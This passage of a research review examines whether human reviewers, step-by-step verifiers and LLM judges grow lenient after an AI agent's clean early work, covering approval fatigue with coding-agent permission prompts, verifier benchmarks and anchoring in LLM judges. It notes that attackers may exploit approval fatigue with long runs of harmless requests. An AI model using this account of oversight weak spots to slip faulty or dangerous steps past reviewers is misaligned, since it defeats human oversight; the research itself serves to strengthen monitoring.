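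The researchers acknowledge that this comparison probably understates the growth in trust. True advice was more persuasive, and the advice was mostly true in the first conversations but true only half the time in the last. They therefore ran a fairer comparison, starting from the first conversation with advisers that were right half the time. Against that baseline, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%, a carry-over of 16 percentage points. For AI advisers that went on to be right half the time, it fell to 55%. So about half of the 35-point gap between the two records seems to be trust gained, and half trust lost.

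This is the best evidence in the four experiments that people trust AI more after it succeeds, but it is not strong. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and the result was barely significant and became borderline when they used a larger set of first conversations. The earlier experiments may also have hidden some growth in trust, because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its assigned answer, more often later in a session, whereas GPT-5 never did.

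A good record did not noticeably help human advisers, possibly because many of them argued badly even when told to defend the right answer.

The experiments measured whether people accepted an answer, so they give less evidence about how carefully anyone checked it. Participants could not run a test or look anything up, and they earned no more for being right. The five questions were also unrelated to each other, unlike the steps of a database transfer.

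Students in the first experiment rated the adviser that was never right as unreliable, at 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed its advice. A reviewer who claims to be sceptical may therefore be no harder to persuade. The students also thought this adviser was about equally likely to be mistaken or deliberately misleading them, so a reviewer who notices a strategic agent's bad step may think it was an accident.

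### Errors first or errors last

An older experiment varied only the order of an AI system's errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name that had supposedly come from an image classifier. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology.

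The order strongly affected the experts' trust. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and barely raised it, even though every later name was correct. Of these 27 experts, 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout, and only eight said their trust had grown. The novices trusted the system whichever order they saw and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognise the errors.

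The experts still noticed later errors after a good start, which counts against the simple idea that early success makes people careless. But Nourani and colleagues asked people to judge every image, so nobody could stop checking. They also measured trust in the system and did not report how many errors each group missed.

A more recent experiment did count missed errors, in a more realistic setting. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed a visible check on another, and contained a silent defect (a fault the visible checks did not catch) on the remaining one. The order varied between programmers. They knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

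Programmers found a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is consistent with a failure making people alert and a single success relaxing them again.

The result is fragile, though, and the true effect is probably smaller. The group with a correct task in between had only six people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with detection rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The drop to 9% is also odd, because programmers found around 40% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure. If one success merely cancelled the effect of a failure, detection should have returned to about 40%.

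Feedback had a clearer effect. After the first round, programmers saw how their three solutions had performed, and they then found 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Practice could explain some of that improvement. But they did not get better at knowing when they had missed something. Over both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the solutions in which they had missed a defect.

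Before this experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described carry-over almost exactly: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviews show that some people believe they relax after a good start, but they don't measure how many errors those people miss as a result.

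### One dangerous command among many

In Anthropic's much larger August 2026 study of Claude Code, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They worked in a specially built coding environment and knew that a research vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was watching for.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even if growing trust explained that whole 12-point drop, it would not explain most of the failures, since about 83% did not block the command even early in a session, before the agent had built up a long record.

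Trust may explain much less than that, since tiredness and habit would produce the same decline. The company does not say whether it timed the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests before seeing the dangerous command could have been the ones who approved requests fastest from the start. All the testers were also working on somebody else's project, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted.

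Anthropic was promoting an automatic check to replace manual approval, so it had an interest in making manual approval look as bad as possible. A fairer test of human review might have had people work on their own code and review fewer requests, with more information about each.

Data from ordinary use point towards habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The same people are using the same agent, so a general belief that the agent is reliable can't explain the difference. The two rates don't directly measure care, because users can reject plans over taste as well as errors, and most permission requests are probably harmless. Still, a reviewer who approves single commands with little thought may pay proper attention when asked to consider the work as a whole.

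Others in the field also tend to explain the problem without mentioning trust. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the announcement, wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of permission requests, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause such fatigue on purpose. In such an attack, a long run of harmless requests would help the attacker whether it made the reviewer trusting or merely bored.

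### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, covers real users over a longer period. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn here is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the moment it stops.)

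One interpretation is that people stop checking each action as the agent proves reliable. Even experienced users let 91% of turns run without interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes roughly this view, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

Anthropic prefers the reading that experienced users have moved their attention to where it matters. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with Anthropic's reading, since staff had good reason to step in less if the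 agent was making fewer mistakes.

But more interruptions do not necessarily mean that users caught more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed, or because they wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance no matter how carefully the user watches.

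The rise in automatic approval is also an imperfect measure of trust. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day if they had known about it. The study compares people at different levels of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users. They may have been more willing to give the agent freedom from the start.

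Neither reading can be confirmed without knowing how many harmful actions users missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing users with deliberately planted errors. If experienced users caught more of them than new users did on similar tasks, while approving fewer actions, their attention would be better placed. If they caught fewer, their extra interruptions would not be making up for the drop in approvals.

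### A process that looks reasonable

The three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues help explain how a reviewer can look at an agent's work and still accept a wrong result. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company and a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

In the first study, people supervised the agent as it worked and could change its plan or take over the browser. They still got a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, which only three of the users noticed. Another user saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

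The second study asked people to judge finished work using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong results when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong result often said that the process had looked reasonable. In the database transfer, a flowchart showing "inspect, back up, test, transfer" would look reasonable, while a list of assumptions might include "customers without a phone number are not needed".

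For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked such a list to the full record. Twelve new participants judged 77% of the results correctly with the interface and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much. But when they wrongly accepted a result, they were more confident with the interface (4.8 out of 7) than without it (3.6). Many had checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

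This resembles carry-over, except that people verified the easiest part rather than the earliest. In an agent's work, the earliest steps are often also the easiest to check, such as listing the tables in a database. A reviewer who remembers checking some of the work may feel equally sure of the rest. But none of the three studies varied which part people checked, so they can't show that checking one part caused people to miss errors in another.

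### Earned or given?

The evidence so far suggests that people mostly trust an AI system from the start and then fail to withdraw that trust. AI advisers were highly persuasive before they had any track record, Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands early in the session, and novices trusted the insect classifier regardless of the order of its errors. People do seem to trust an AI somewhat more when they know its earlier work was right, but the best estimate of the increase, 16 percentage points, comes from an unplanned comparison.

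A clean start may therefore do harm mainly by giving the reviewer no reason to doubt the agent. If so, showing reviewers mistakes the agent has made on similar jobs would help more than hiding its good early work. Encouragingly, the programmers who saw the results of their first round went on to find nearly twice as many silent defects. But people can also become too suspicious and stay that way, as the experts did after seeing the insect classifier fail early.

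An experiment could settle the question by having everyone review steps 11 to 40 of the same database transfer, with the faulty rule at step 27. Only what they do beforehand would vary. One group would read a neutral description of steps 1 to 10. A second would check those steps, find them correct and have this confirmed. A third would check a version with one fault, which the experimenter would point out and correct. A fourth would read the neutral description and check ten correct steps of a human colleague's work on another job, which should be just as tiring but give them no reason to trust the agent.

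The explanations predict different miss rates at step 27, compared with the group that only read the description:

| What the reviewer does first | Trust given at the start | Trust earned by success | Tiredness | Habit of approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks ten correct steps by the agent | Same | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Checks ten steps by the agent, one faulty | Lower | Same or lower | Higher | About the same |
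| Checks ten correct steps by a colleague | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |

If more than one explanation is true, the differences between groups would show how much each contributes. The transfer should also include a step that looks odd but is correct, to show whether reviewers with a clean start have become more lenient overall. The experimenter should record how long each person spends on step 27.

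Each reviewer can take part only once, because finding a planted fault would make them more alert. The experiment would need about 160 people in each group, or roughly 650 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 45%. Most of these studies had far fewer people, but Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been enough.

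## How step-by-step verifiers treat earlier steps

Whether a good start makes a step verifier more lenient towards later steps depends partly on the examples its developers used to train it.

### From final answers to steps

A language model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty working, so rewarding only right answers sometimes rewards bad reasoning. Process supervision, which gives feedback on individual steps, grew out of this problem. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding final answers with rewarding steps on maths word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues introduced PRM800K, a large collection of solutions whose steps people had marked as right or wrong. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) credit Uesato's study with showing that feedback on steps makes reasoning more correct, and Lightman's with showing that it works better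 than feedback on final answers alone.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *Process Reward Models That Think* that the PRM800K dataset contains 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions, about seven per solution. Early verifiers were classifiers that gave each step only a score, while many newer ones write out an analysis of each step before judging it. Khalifa and colleagues trained one of these newer verifiers on about 8,000 labels, and it outperformed classifiers trained on roughly a hundred times as many. Language models without this training were less dependable. Changing a few words in their instructions could move their scores by three or four points, and they sometimes tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution.

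Some developers also train a model to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model continue each partial solution ten times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They kept this prediction separate from the score for the latest step, because a step that merely restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. Such a prediction would help a reviewer decide whether to accept a continuation, but it requires tasks with known answers, which rules out tasks like a database transfer.

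### Labels stop at the first mistake

The labels for each solution in PRM800K stop at the first wrong step, as Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPRM*. This saves work and avoids having to judge steps that build on a mistake. Suppose step 5 wrongly concludes that *x* is 3, and step 6 doubles it to get 6. Step 6 follows from step 5 but is still false, so annotators could reasonably disagree about how to mark it.

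As a result, a verifier trained on these labels learns only from steps that follow correct ones, and never learns how to score a step that follows an error. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) gives an example in which one kind of verifier assigned high scores to steps after a fatal error. The paper attributes these scores to training on final outcomes rather than to missing labels, and it uses the example to promote a rival method, so the example only illustrates what can go wrong.

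### Multiplying the steps

To score a whole chain, a verifier can multiply its scores for the steps:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step 40 right, given steps 1 to 39 right)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require the steps to be independent. Labels after the first mistake are also unnecessary, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps being right.

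If each of 40 steps has a 98% chance of being right when the steps before it are right, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. If a perfect reviewer then confirms that steps 1 to 10 are right, the chance rises only to 0.98³⁰, or 55%. To reach 95% without the review, each step would need about a 99.87% chance of being right.

Slightly too much trust in each step compounds over a long chain. If a verifier gives each step a 99% chance of being correct when the true figure is 98%, it will give a 40-step chain a 67% chance of being correct instead of 45%.

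Some developers use the lowest step score instead of the product of all the step scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier research by multiplying scores from verifiers that classify steps as right or wrong, and taking the minimum for verifiers whose scores are not probabilities. The minimum exposes a single terrible step well but ignores the number of steps, so forty steps at 98% each would score 98%, the same as one step at 98%.

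### Reading the prefix without trusting it

Each factor after the first depends on the earlier steps, so a verifier logically has to read them. It can't check the rule at step 27 without the earlier steps that specify what the tables contain and whether a customer may lack a phone number.

Carry-over, by contrast, would mean giving step 27 a higher score because the agent had made a careful backup, even though the backup has no bearing on whether the rule is right. As with human reviewers, an experimenter could separate the two by replacing steps 1 to 26 with a neutral description of both databases.

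A good record on earlier steps can still be legitimate evidence when the verifier is unsure about a step. But as the earlier calculation showed, ten clean steps add little evidence when the expected error rate is already low, so they should hardly change the score.

### Passing a bad step or rejecting a good one

Balcan and colleagues formalize the same conditional judgment. Their verifier receives a problem and the steps so far, and answers yes if the last step is valid, assuming all earlier steps are correct. If an earlier step is wrong, the verifier may answer anything. To check a whole chain, it examines step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on, and reports the first step it rejects. If it accepts a faulty step, its verdicts on later steps are not guaranteed to be correct.

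The verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A *soundness* mistake is passing a faulty step, so that it reports the first error too late or not at all. A *completeness* mistake is rejecting a correct step, so that it reports an error too early. Balcan and colleagues argue that soundness mistakes are often worse, because the system builds on the faulty step, whereas after a completeness mistake it can ask for another attempt.

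The difference can be very large. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each next step right, provided the earlier ones are right, and a verifier lets it try each step up to ten times. The chance of 40 correct steps is then:

| Verifier | Chance that all 40 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None, with one attempt at each step | About one in a trillion |
| Makes no mistakes | 96% |
| Rejects 5% of sound steps | 94% |
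| Passes 5% of faulty steps | 14% |

False alarms matter more when retrying takes a lot of resources or a person has to investigate each one. Balcan and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the user sets a penalty for each kind of mistake.

They also show that a learner that must never pass a faulty step can raise many false alarms. Suppose it has 1,024 candidate rules for judging steps, one of which always agrees with a human expert. After each chain, the expert reveals where the first error was. To never pass a faulty step, the learner must stop at the first step that any surviving candidate rejects. Each false alarm may eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case the learner raises 1,023 of them. If it instead follows the majority of surviving candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes, but these may include passing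 faulty steps.

Letting the learner pass a few faulty steps during training greatly lowers the limit on its total mistakes. By the paper's formula, a learner that may pass one faulty step makes at most 44 mistakes in total, and one that may pass two makes at most 18. A developer who can tolerate a few such mistakes in a safe training environment could therefore get a usable verifier much sooner. The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is perfect, which nobody can promise for real agents.

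### How well verifiers find the first error

ProcessBench is the standard test of whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. It measures the percentage of faulty solutions in which the verifier picks out that step and the percentage of correct solutions it passes. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

Zhang and colleagues published a comparison in November 2026, from which these results come:

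| Verifier | First error found, school problems | First error found, olympiad-level problems | Correct solutions passed, olympiad-level problems | Average F1 on all four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 32% | 14% | 73% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53% | 30% | 86% | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B | 62% | 73% | 78% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | 89% | 75% | 92% | 87.9 |

GPRM-14B, the paper's own verifier, does well for its size but is still well behind o1-mini, a general reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. The comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so it understates what the best current models can do.

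Parts of ProcessBench have also become too easy. *Reasoning Jury* reports that modern models have effectively saturated two of ProcessBench's four problem sets, and warns that they may have seen the problems in the other two in training. According to *OPV* (2025), most models that reason at length score above 90% when they only have to say whether a solution contains an error. Finding the error is harder, especially for open-source models.

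Verifiers also do much worse on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests them on frontier models' answers to recent, open-ended maths questions, using labels that took people more than 500 hours to produce. One verifier scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same kind of task in Hard2Verify. A good score on old problems therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier can check a new model's best work.

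Agents' trajectories are also hard to check. Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers on failed trajectories from three kinds of agent task. GPT-4.1, simply asked to find the earliest error, was right 28% of the time, and GPRM-14B was right 54%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests 20 models on trajectories from agents that use tools. It also scores the models on finding the first error, partly because this measure does not depend on a trajectory's length.

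These scores vary by type of problem or task, but they don't show whether a verifier misses more errors at step 30 than at step 3. The closest evidence comes from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which tested whether two fairly small models could locate the first error in faulty ProcessBench solutions. They were right between 32% and 52% of the time, compared with about 20% for the best strategy based on position alone, so they were clearly reading the steps rather than guessing by position. On average, they placed the error near the middle of the solution, but that average can't show whether a clean start made them miss late errors.

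### Where an error enters and where it shows

The formal theory assumes that an expert can judge a step from the problem and the steps before it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that this assumption fails for some errors, because a faulty step can look fine until its consequences appear in later steps.

In one medical example, a model explains what is damaging the pancreas of a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. The planted error is at step 2, where the model commits to a cause without enough support. Steps 3 and 4 plausibly discuss genetic risk and immune cells. The explanation says nothing plainly wrong until step 5, where it mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug. A verifier that read forwards placed the error at step 5. A reviewer who checked only the first four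 steps could easily have passed them.

A very careful reader might still have objected at step 2, since the claim there lacked support. The example therefore shows that verifiers can miss such errors, not that the errors are impossible to catch without reading on. Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the study of failed agent runs) also prove that if two chains look equally sound when each step is compared only with the steps before it, no method limited to those comparisons can tell which chain goes wrong later. They don't measure how often this happens in practice.

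Their own method compares each step with the next one as well as with the earlier ones. When the two comparisons disagree, it examines the steps more closely, then tries repairing the suspect steps to see whether the inconsistency disappears. This made little difference on short arithmetic problems, but on the longest ones it raised the score of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 47% to 57%.

The method found more of the planted medical errors than the forward-reading verifier with all four models tested, but it usually also rejected more correct reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, it located 40% of first errors and passed 71% of correct chains, compared with 28% and 82% for the forward-reading verifier.

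Zhang and colleagues also found that later steps help a verifier judge the current one. Theirs receives the whole solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. In a smaller version of the model, hiding the later steps reduced the ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 56.3. Some steps that looked like errors turned out to be useful detours, so later steps can show that a suspicious step was useful as well as reveal an error. When the solution was already complete, including the later steps added only about 10% to the text the model had to process.

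Showing the verifier its own past verdicts had a less consistent effect. It raised the ProcessBench score by 11 points when the verifier could also see later steps, but slightly lowered the score when the verifier couldn't. On another benchmark, the verdicts helped in both cases. The experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it can't rule out that a series of "correct" verdicts also made the verifier more lenient on the next step, as can happen with LLM judges.

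The early steps of a solution may pass a check and still contain an error. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The first ten steps are then all right 82% of the time. If a reviewer passes them whenever they are all right, and 30% of the time when they are not, then ten steps that pass are all right 94% of the time. After a pass, the chance that all 40 steps are right is 51%, compared with 55% if the check were perfect.

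### Linking each step to its premises

One way to limit what a verifier takes from earlier text is to show it less of that text. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first ask a language model which earlier steps, or *premises*, each new step needs. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only those premises. Finally, a simple program marks any step that is valid in itself but rests on a faulty premise.

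Showing the model only a step's premises, instead of all the preceding text, helped most with errors inherited from earlier steps. In school-level solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 13% of inherited errors with all the preceding text and 45% with only the premises. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 12% and 58%. Both models also got better at recognising new errors, though by less.

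Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant text. Removing evidence of the agent's good record might also have helped, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Much of the gain on inherited errors probably comes from the final marking, which doesn't require the model to notice anything new once it has found the original fault.

The method requires an extra pass to find the premises, and a missed premise can make a sound step look unjustified. Larger models found more than 90% of the premises in most tests. Asking about every pair of steps separately would take 780 questions for a 40-step chain instead of about 40, and was generally less accurate. The method also raises more false alarms. In solutions with wrong answers, Llama's accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%, while GPT-4o's fell by less than two percentage points.

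Wang and colleagues tested premise-linking with four models on ProcessBench's school problems. Compared with judging the whole solution at once, it located the first error in more solutions with two models and in fewer with the other two, and it passed fewer correct solutions with three of the four. Premise-linking looks promising for tracing the effects of a known mistake, but less reliable as a general improvement over judging whole solutions.

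Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models recognised errors planted in correct solutions more easily than natural errors. With all the text visible, GPT-4o's average accuracy on school problems was 75% for solutions with planted errors and 54% for those with natural ones. A verifier will therefore probably miss more natural errors than a test with planted errors suggests.

### Trusting earlier claims in proportion

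A verifier can also rely on each earlier claim in proportion to how well supported it is. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ARES. ARES starts from the facts given in the problem and asks a language model how likely they are to support the first claim. If the answer is 60%, ARES keeps the claim as a premise in about 60% of its simulated readings of the reasoning. It does the same for each later claim, using the premises kept in that reading. A claim's final score is its average level of support over all the readings.

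Suppose a second claim has 95% support if the first is kept and 10% if it isn't. Its score is:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%

A verifier that took all the earlier text as given would score it at 95%.

To test ARES, You and colleagues created chains of abstract rules and removed from each a rule it relied on. In one example, the chain used a rule that didn't exist to reach a result, then applied a real rule to that result. A method that accepted all earlier text rejected the first of these steps but gave the second a perfect score, while ARES rejected both.

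With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, ARES scored 0.903 on these chains, using a version of F1 that gives equal weight to sound and unsound steps. The method that accepted all earlier text scored 0.491, and the one that judged the whole chain at once scored 0.628. ARES still scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

On more natural reasoning, ARES had little or no advantage. It scored 0.640 and 0.708 on two such benchmarks, compared with 0.596 and 0.699 for the method that accepted earlier text. Judging the whole chain did about as well on the first benchmark and much worse on the second. With a smaller underlying model, ARES lost its advantage on both. You et al. suggest that natural chains contain fewer inherited errors and that annotators don't always mark them. If so, the habit of stopping at the first mistake may also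 hide some of the benefit of methods like ARES.

ARES needs many more calls to a language model than a single reading does. For ten claims, its usual settings require 265 simulated readings. By the same formula, a 40-step chain would need 335 readings, or up to 13,400 judgments. Many readings contain the same premises, so the program can reuse earlier answers, and in the experiments it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of calls. Looser settings, with 17 readings instead of 265, made little difference on the artificial chains and reduced accuracy somewhat on the natural ones.

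The statistical guarantee limits the error from using a finite number of readings, but not the error in the language model's judgments. If the model assigns 99% probability to a false claim, ARES will keep that claim in nearly every reading. Premise-linking has the same weakness because it also judges each step only by what came before, so neither method can detect an error in the prefix that only later steps reveal.

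### When a step is missing

The product formula has a factor for each step in the chain but none for a missing step. In the database transfer, the agent never compares the two databases before deleting the backup. A verifier could give all 40 steps a high score without detecting the omission. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their basic theory, which checks whether each step is valid but not whether the chain makes progress towards its goal.

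People are also bad at noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a scene. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a critical step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error | Average trust in the system (1–7) |
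|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

People reported errors about 24 percentage points more often in explanations with an omission than in sound explanations, and about 54 points more often in explanations with a contradiction. Confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed how much people said they trusted the system.

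Omissions were also the hardest errors to detect for AI models given the same task. Park and colleagues report that omissions were the most common error in explanations from six models that work with images and text, so the errors reviewers are worst at catching may be the ones they encounter most often. But moral judgments are more open to dispute than maths or database work, and people may disagree about which steps an explanation needs. The gap could be smaller when a task has clear requirements.

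Premise-linking and ARES can catch some omissions, because a claim with a missing premise should lack support. But deleting a backup is a valid command whether or not anyone has compared the databases, so a verifier that checks only validity may pass it. To catch this kind of omission, a reviewer can list the checks the task requires before reading the agent's work. For the transfer, the list would include comparing the number of customers in the two databases, which would have exposed the faulty rule at step 27.

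## Do AI judges and monitors carry trust forward?

If an LLM judge or monitor becomes more lenient as it works, something like trust might explain it, since LLMs don't get tired. Developers often save money by putting many items through one conversation, where the judge reads its own earlier verdicts before giving the next one.

### Earlier verdicts on other items

The largest test of this is Temkit's, which is also the source of the bias score used earlier as a template for measuring carry-over. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 code samples, comments and meals. Most of the models judged each item ten times alone and ten times after each of three kinds of history, which contained mostly rejections, mostly approvals or an even mix. The test took 84,088 calls in total. All the verdicts in the histories were correct, as they would be if a reviewer had properly checked a prefix.

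On average, the history shifted verdicts by about 5 percentage points. Ten of the 12 models shifted significantly, nine in one direction and the small Qwen3 4B in the other. The most common verdict changed in 15% of the combinations of model, item and history, and in 29% of those involving code. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because when a model gives two answers about equally often, the majority can differ from one set of ten verdicts to the next.

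Borderline items moved most. The average shift was 13.5 points when a model's answers had varied on an item judged alone, compared with 4.1 points when it had given the same answer every time. Clearly bad items hardly moved. A model would therefore probably still reject an obvious fault after a string of approvals, but it might accept a debatable one.

Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. By the earlier formula, a reviewer who starts with no idea of the error rate (*b* = 1) and learns from the record should put the chance that the next item is good at 86% after five passes and 98% after 50. The models seem to have reacted to the presence of a history regardless of how much evidence it contained.

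### Which way the verdicts moved

The size of the shift is clearer than its direction. Temkit writes that a history of rejections made the models reject more. But the average score after rejections was negative, which under the study's own formula would mean that the models moved away from the earlier majority and rejected less.

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Temkit's description | What the formula implies |
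|---|---|---|---|
| 90% rejections | −11.3 points | More rejections | Fewer rejections |
| 90% approvals | +5.3 points | Somewhat more approvals | Somewhat more approvals |
| Half and half | −10.1 points | More rejections | Fewer rejections |

A separate test supports the formula. Temkit measured how likely two of the models were to begin their answer to a question about code with "yes". The probabilities were 13% and 14% when the models judged the code alone. Both rose after histories of rejections as well as histories of approvals.

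On both readings, models approved about 5 points more often after a run of approvals than when they judged an item alone. This is a small positive carry-over, although it covers all approvals, not only missed errors. The readings differ on the cause. If Temkit's description is right, judges follow the majority, so a clean record makes them lenient. If the formula is right, any history of judging makes them lenient, and a record full of rejections does so more than a clean one, which would mean that they are not rewarding good work.

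Another of Temkit's experiments suggests that judging matters more than the length of the conversation. When 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, replaced 50 evenly mixed verdicts, the average shift on code fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Temkit also placed five rejections at the start, at the end or spread throughout a history of 45 evenly mixed verdicts. The shift was between 36 and 39 points each time, and Temkit concludes that five one-sided verdicts are enough to cause it wherever they occur. But the same two models had shifted by about 38 points on average after 50 evenly mixed verdicts, so the five rejections may have added nothing.

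In the part of the study closest to a clean start followed by errors, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier verdicts as the history. Seven clearly good items came first, then seven borderline ones, then seven clearly bad ones. The rejection rate rose from 7% at the start to 100% by about the first clearly bad item. Temkit presents this as a judge biasing itself, but the items were also getting worse, so an unbiased judge's rejection rate would have risen in much the same way. The result is mildly reassuring, because a run of good items did not lead these models to approve obviously bad ones.

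### A low score from an earlier round

A judge may also see an earlier verdict on the same work, for instance when an agent revises a draft and the prompt still contains the last score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. The judge saw the text alone, the text with a note that it was a revision, or the text with that note, an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked the previous score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text, but they did not tell the judges this.

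Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the full note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.41 points, and its pass rate fell by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B was practically unaffected. Scores for code reviews changed least, by about 0.05 points on average, although Temkit found the largest shifts in code.

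The exact value of the earlier score may not have mattered much. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, the average fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. With the wheel of fortune, by contrast, a higher number led to a higher estimate. The judge may have been reacting to the work having failed before rather than to the number. The experiment can't separate the two because the note added an attempt number as well as a score.

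Warning the judge to ignore the note did not help on the one scoring task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking it to analyse the text step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The judges in the scoring experiment never saw a high previous score, because the researchers had in mind a system where work that passes is not judged again. The experiment therefore shows judges marking decent work down because of a bad record, but it did not test whether a good record would lead them to pass bad work, which would be misplaced trust.

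A second experiment comes somewhat closer. A company's compliance system sorts marketing messages into "compliant", "drifting" and prohibited. The researchers took 219 messages that people had labelled drifting or prohibited, and showed GPT-4.1 one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, as the previous verdict. Roughly half the messages should therefore have carried a false "compliant". Accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 messages correctly without the label, and it switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 of them. The researchers did not report how many of those switches were to "compliant". The warning did help in this experiment, and GPT-4.1 switched on only 7 of 163 messages.

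They also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 real mistakes by the company's original classifier. It corrected 22% of them when it saw only the message, and 11% when it also saw the original verdict. A second reviewer of the database transfer would therefore do better to read the steps before learning that someone had already passed steps 1 to 10.

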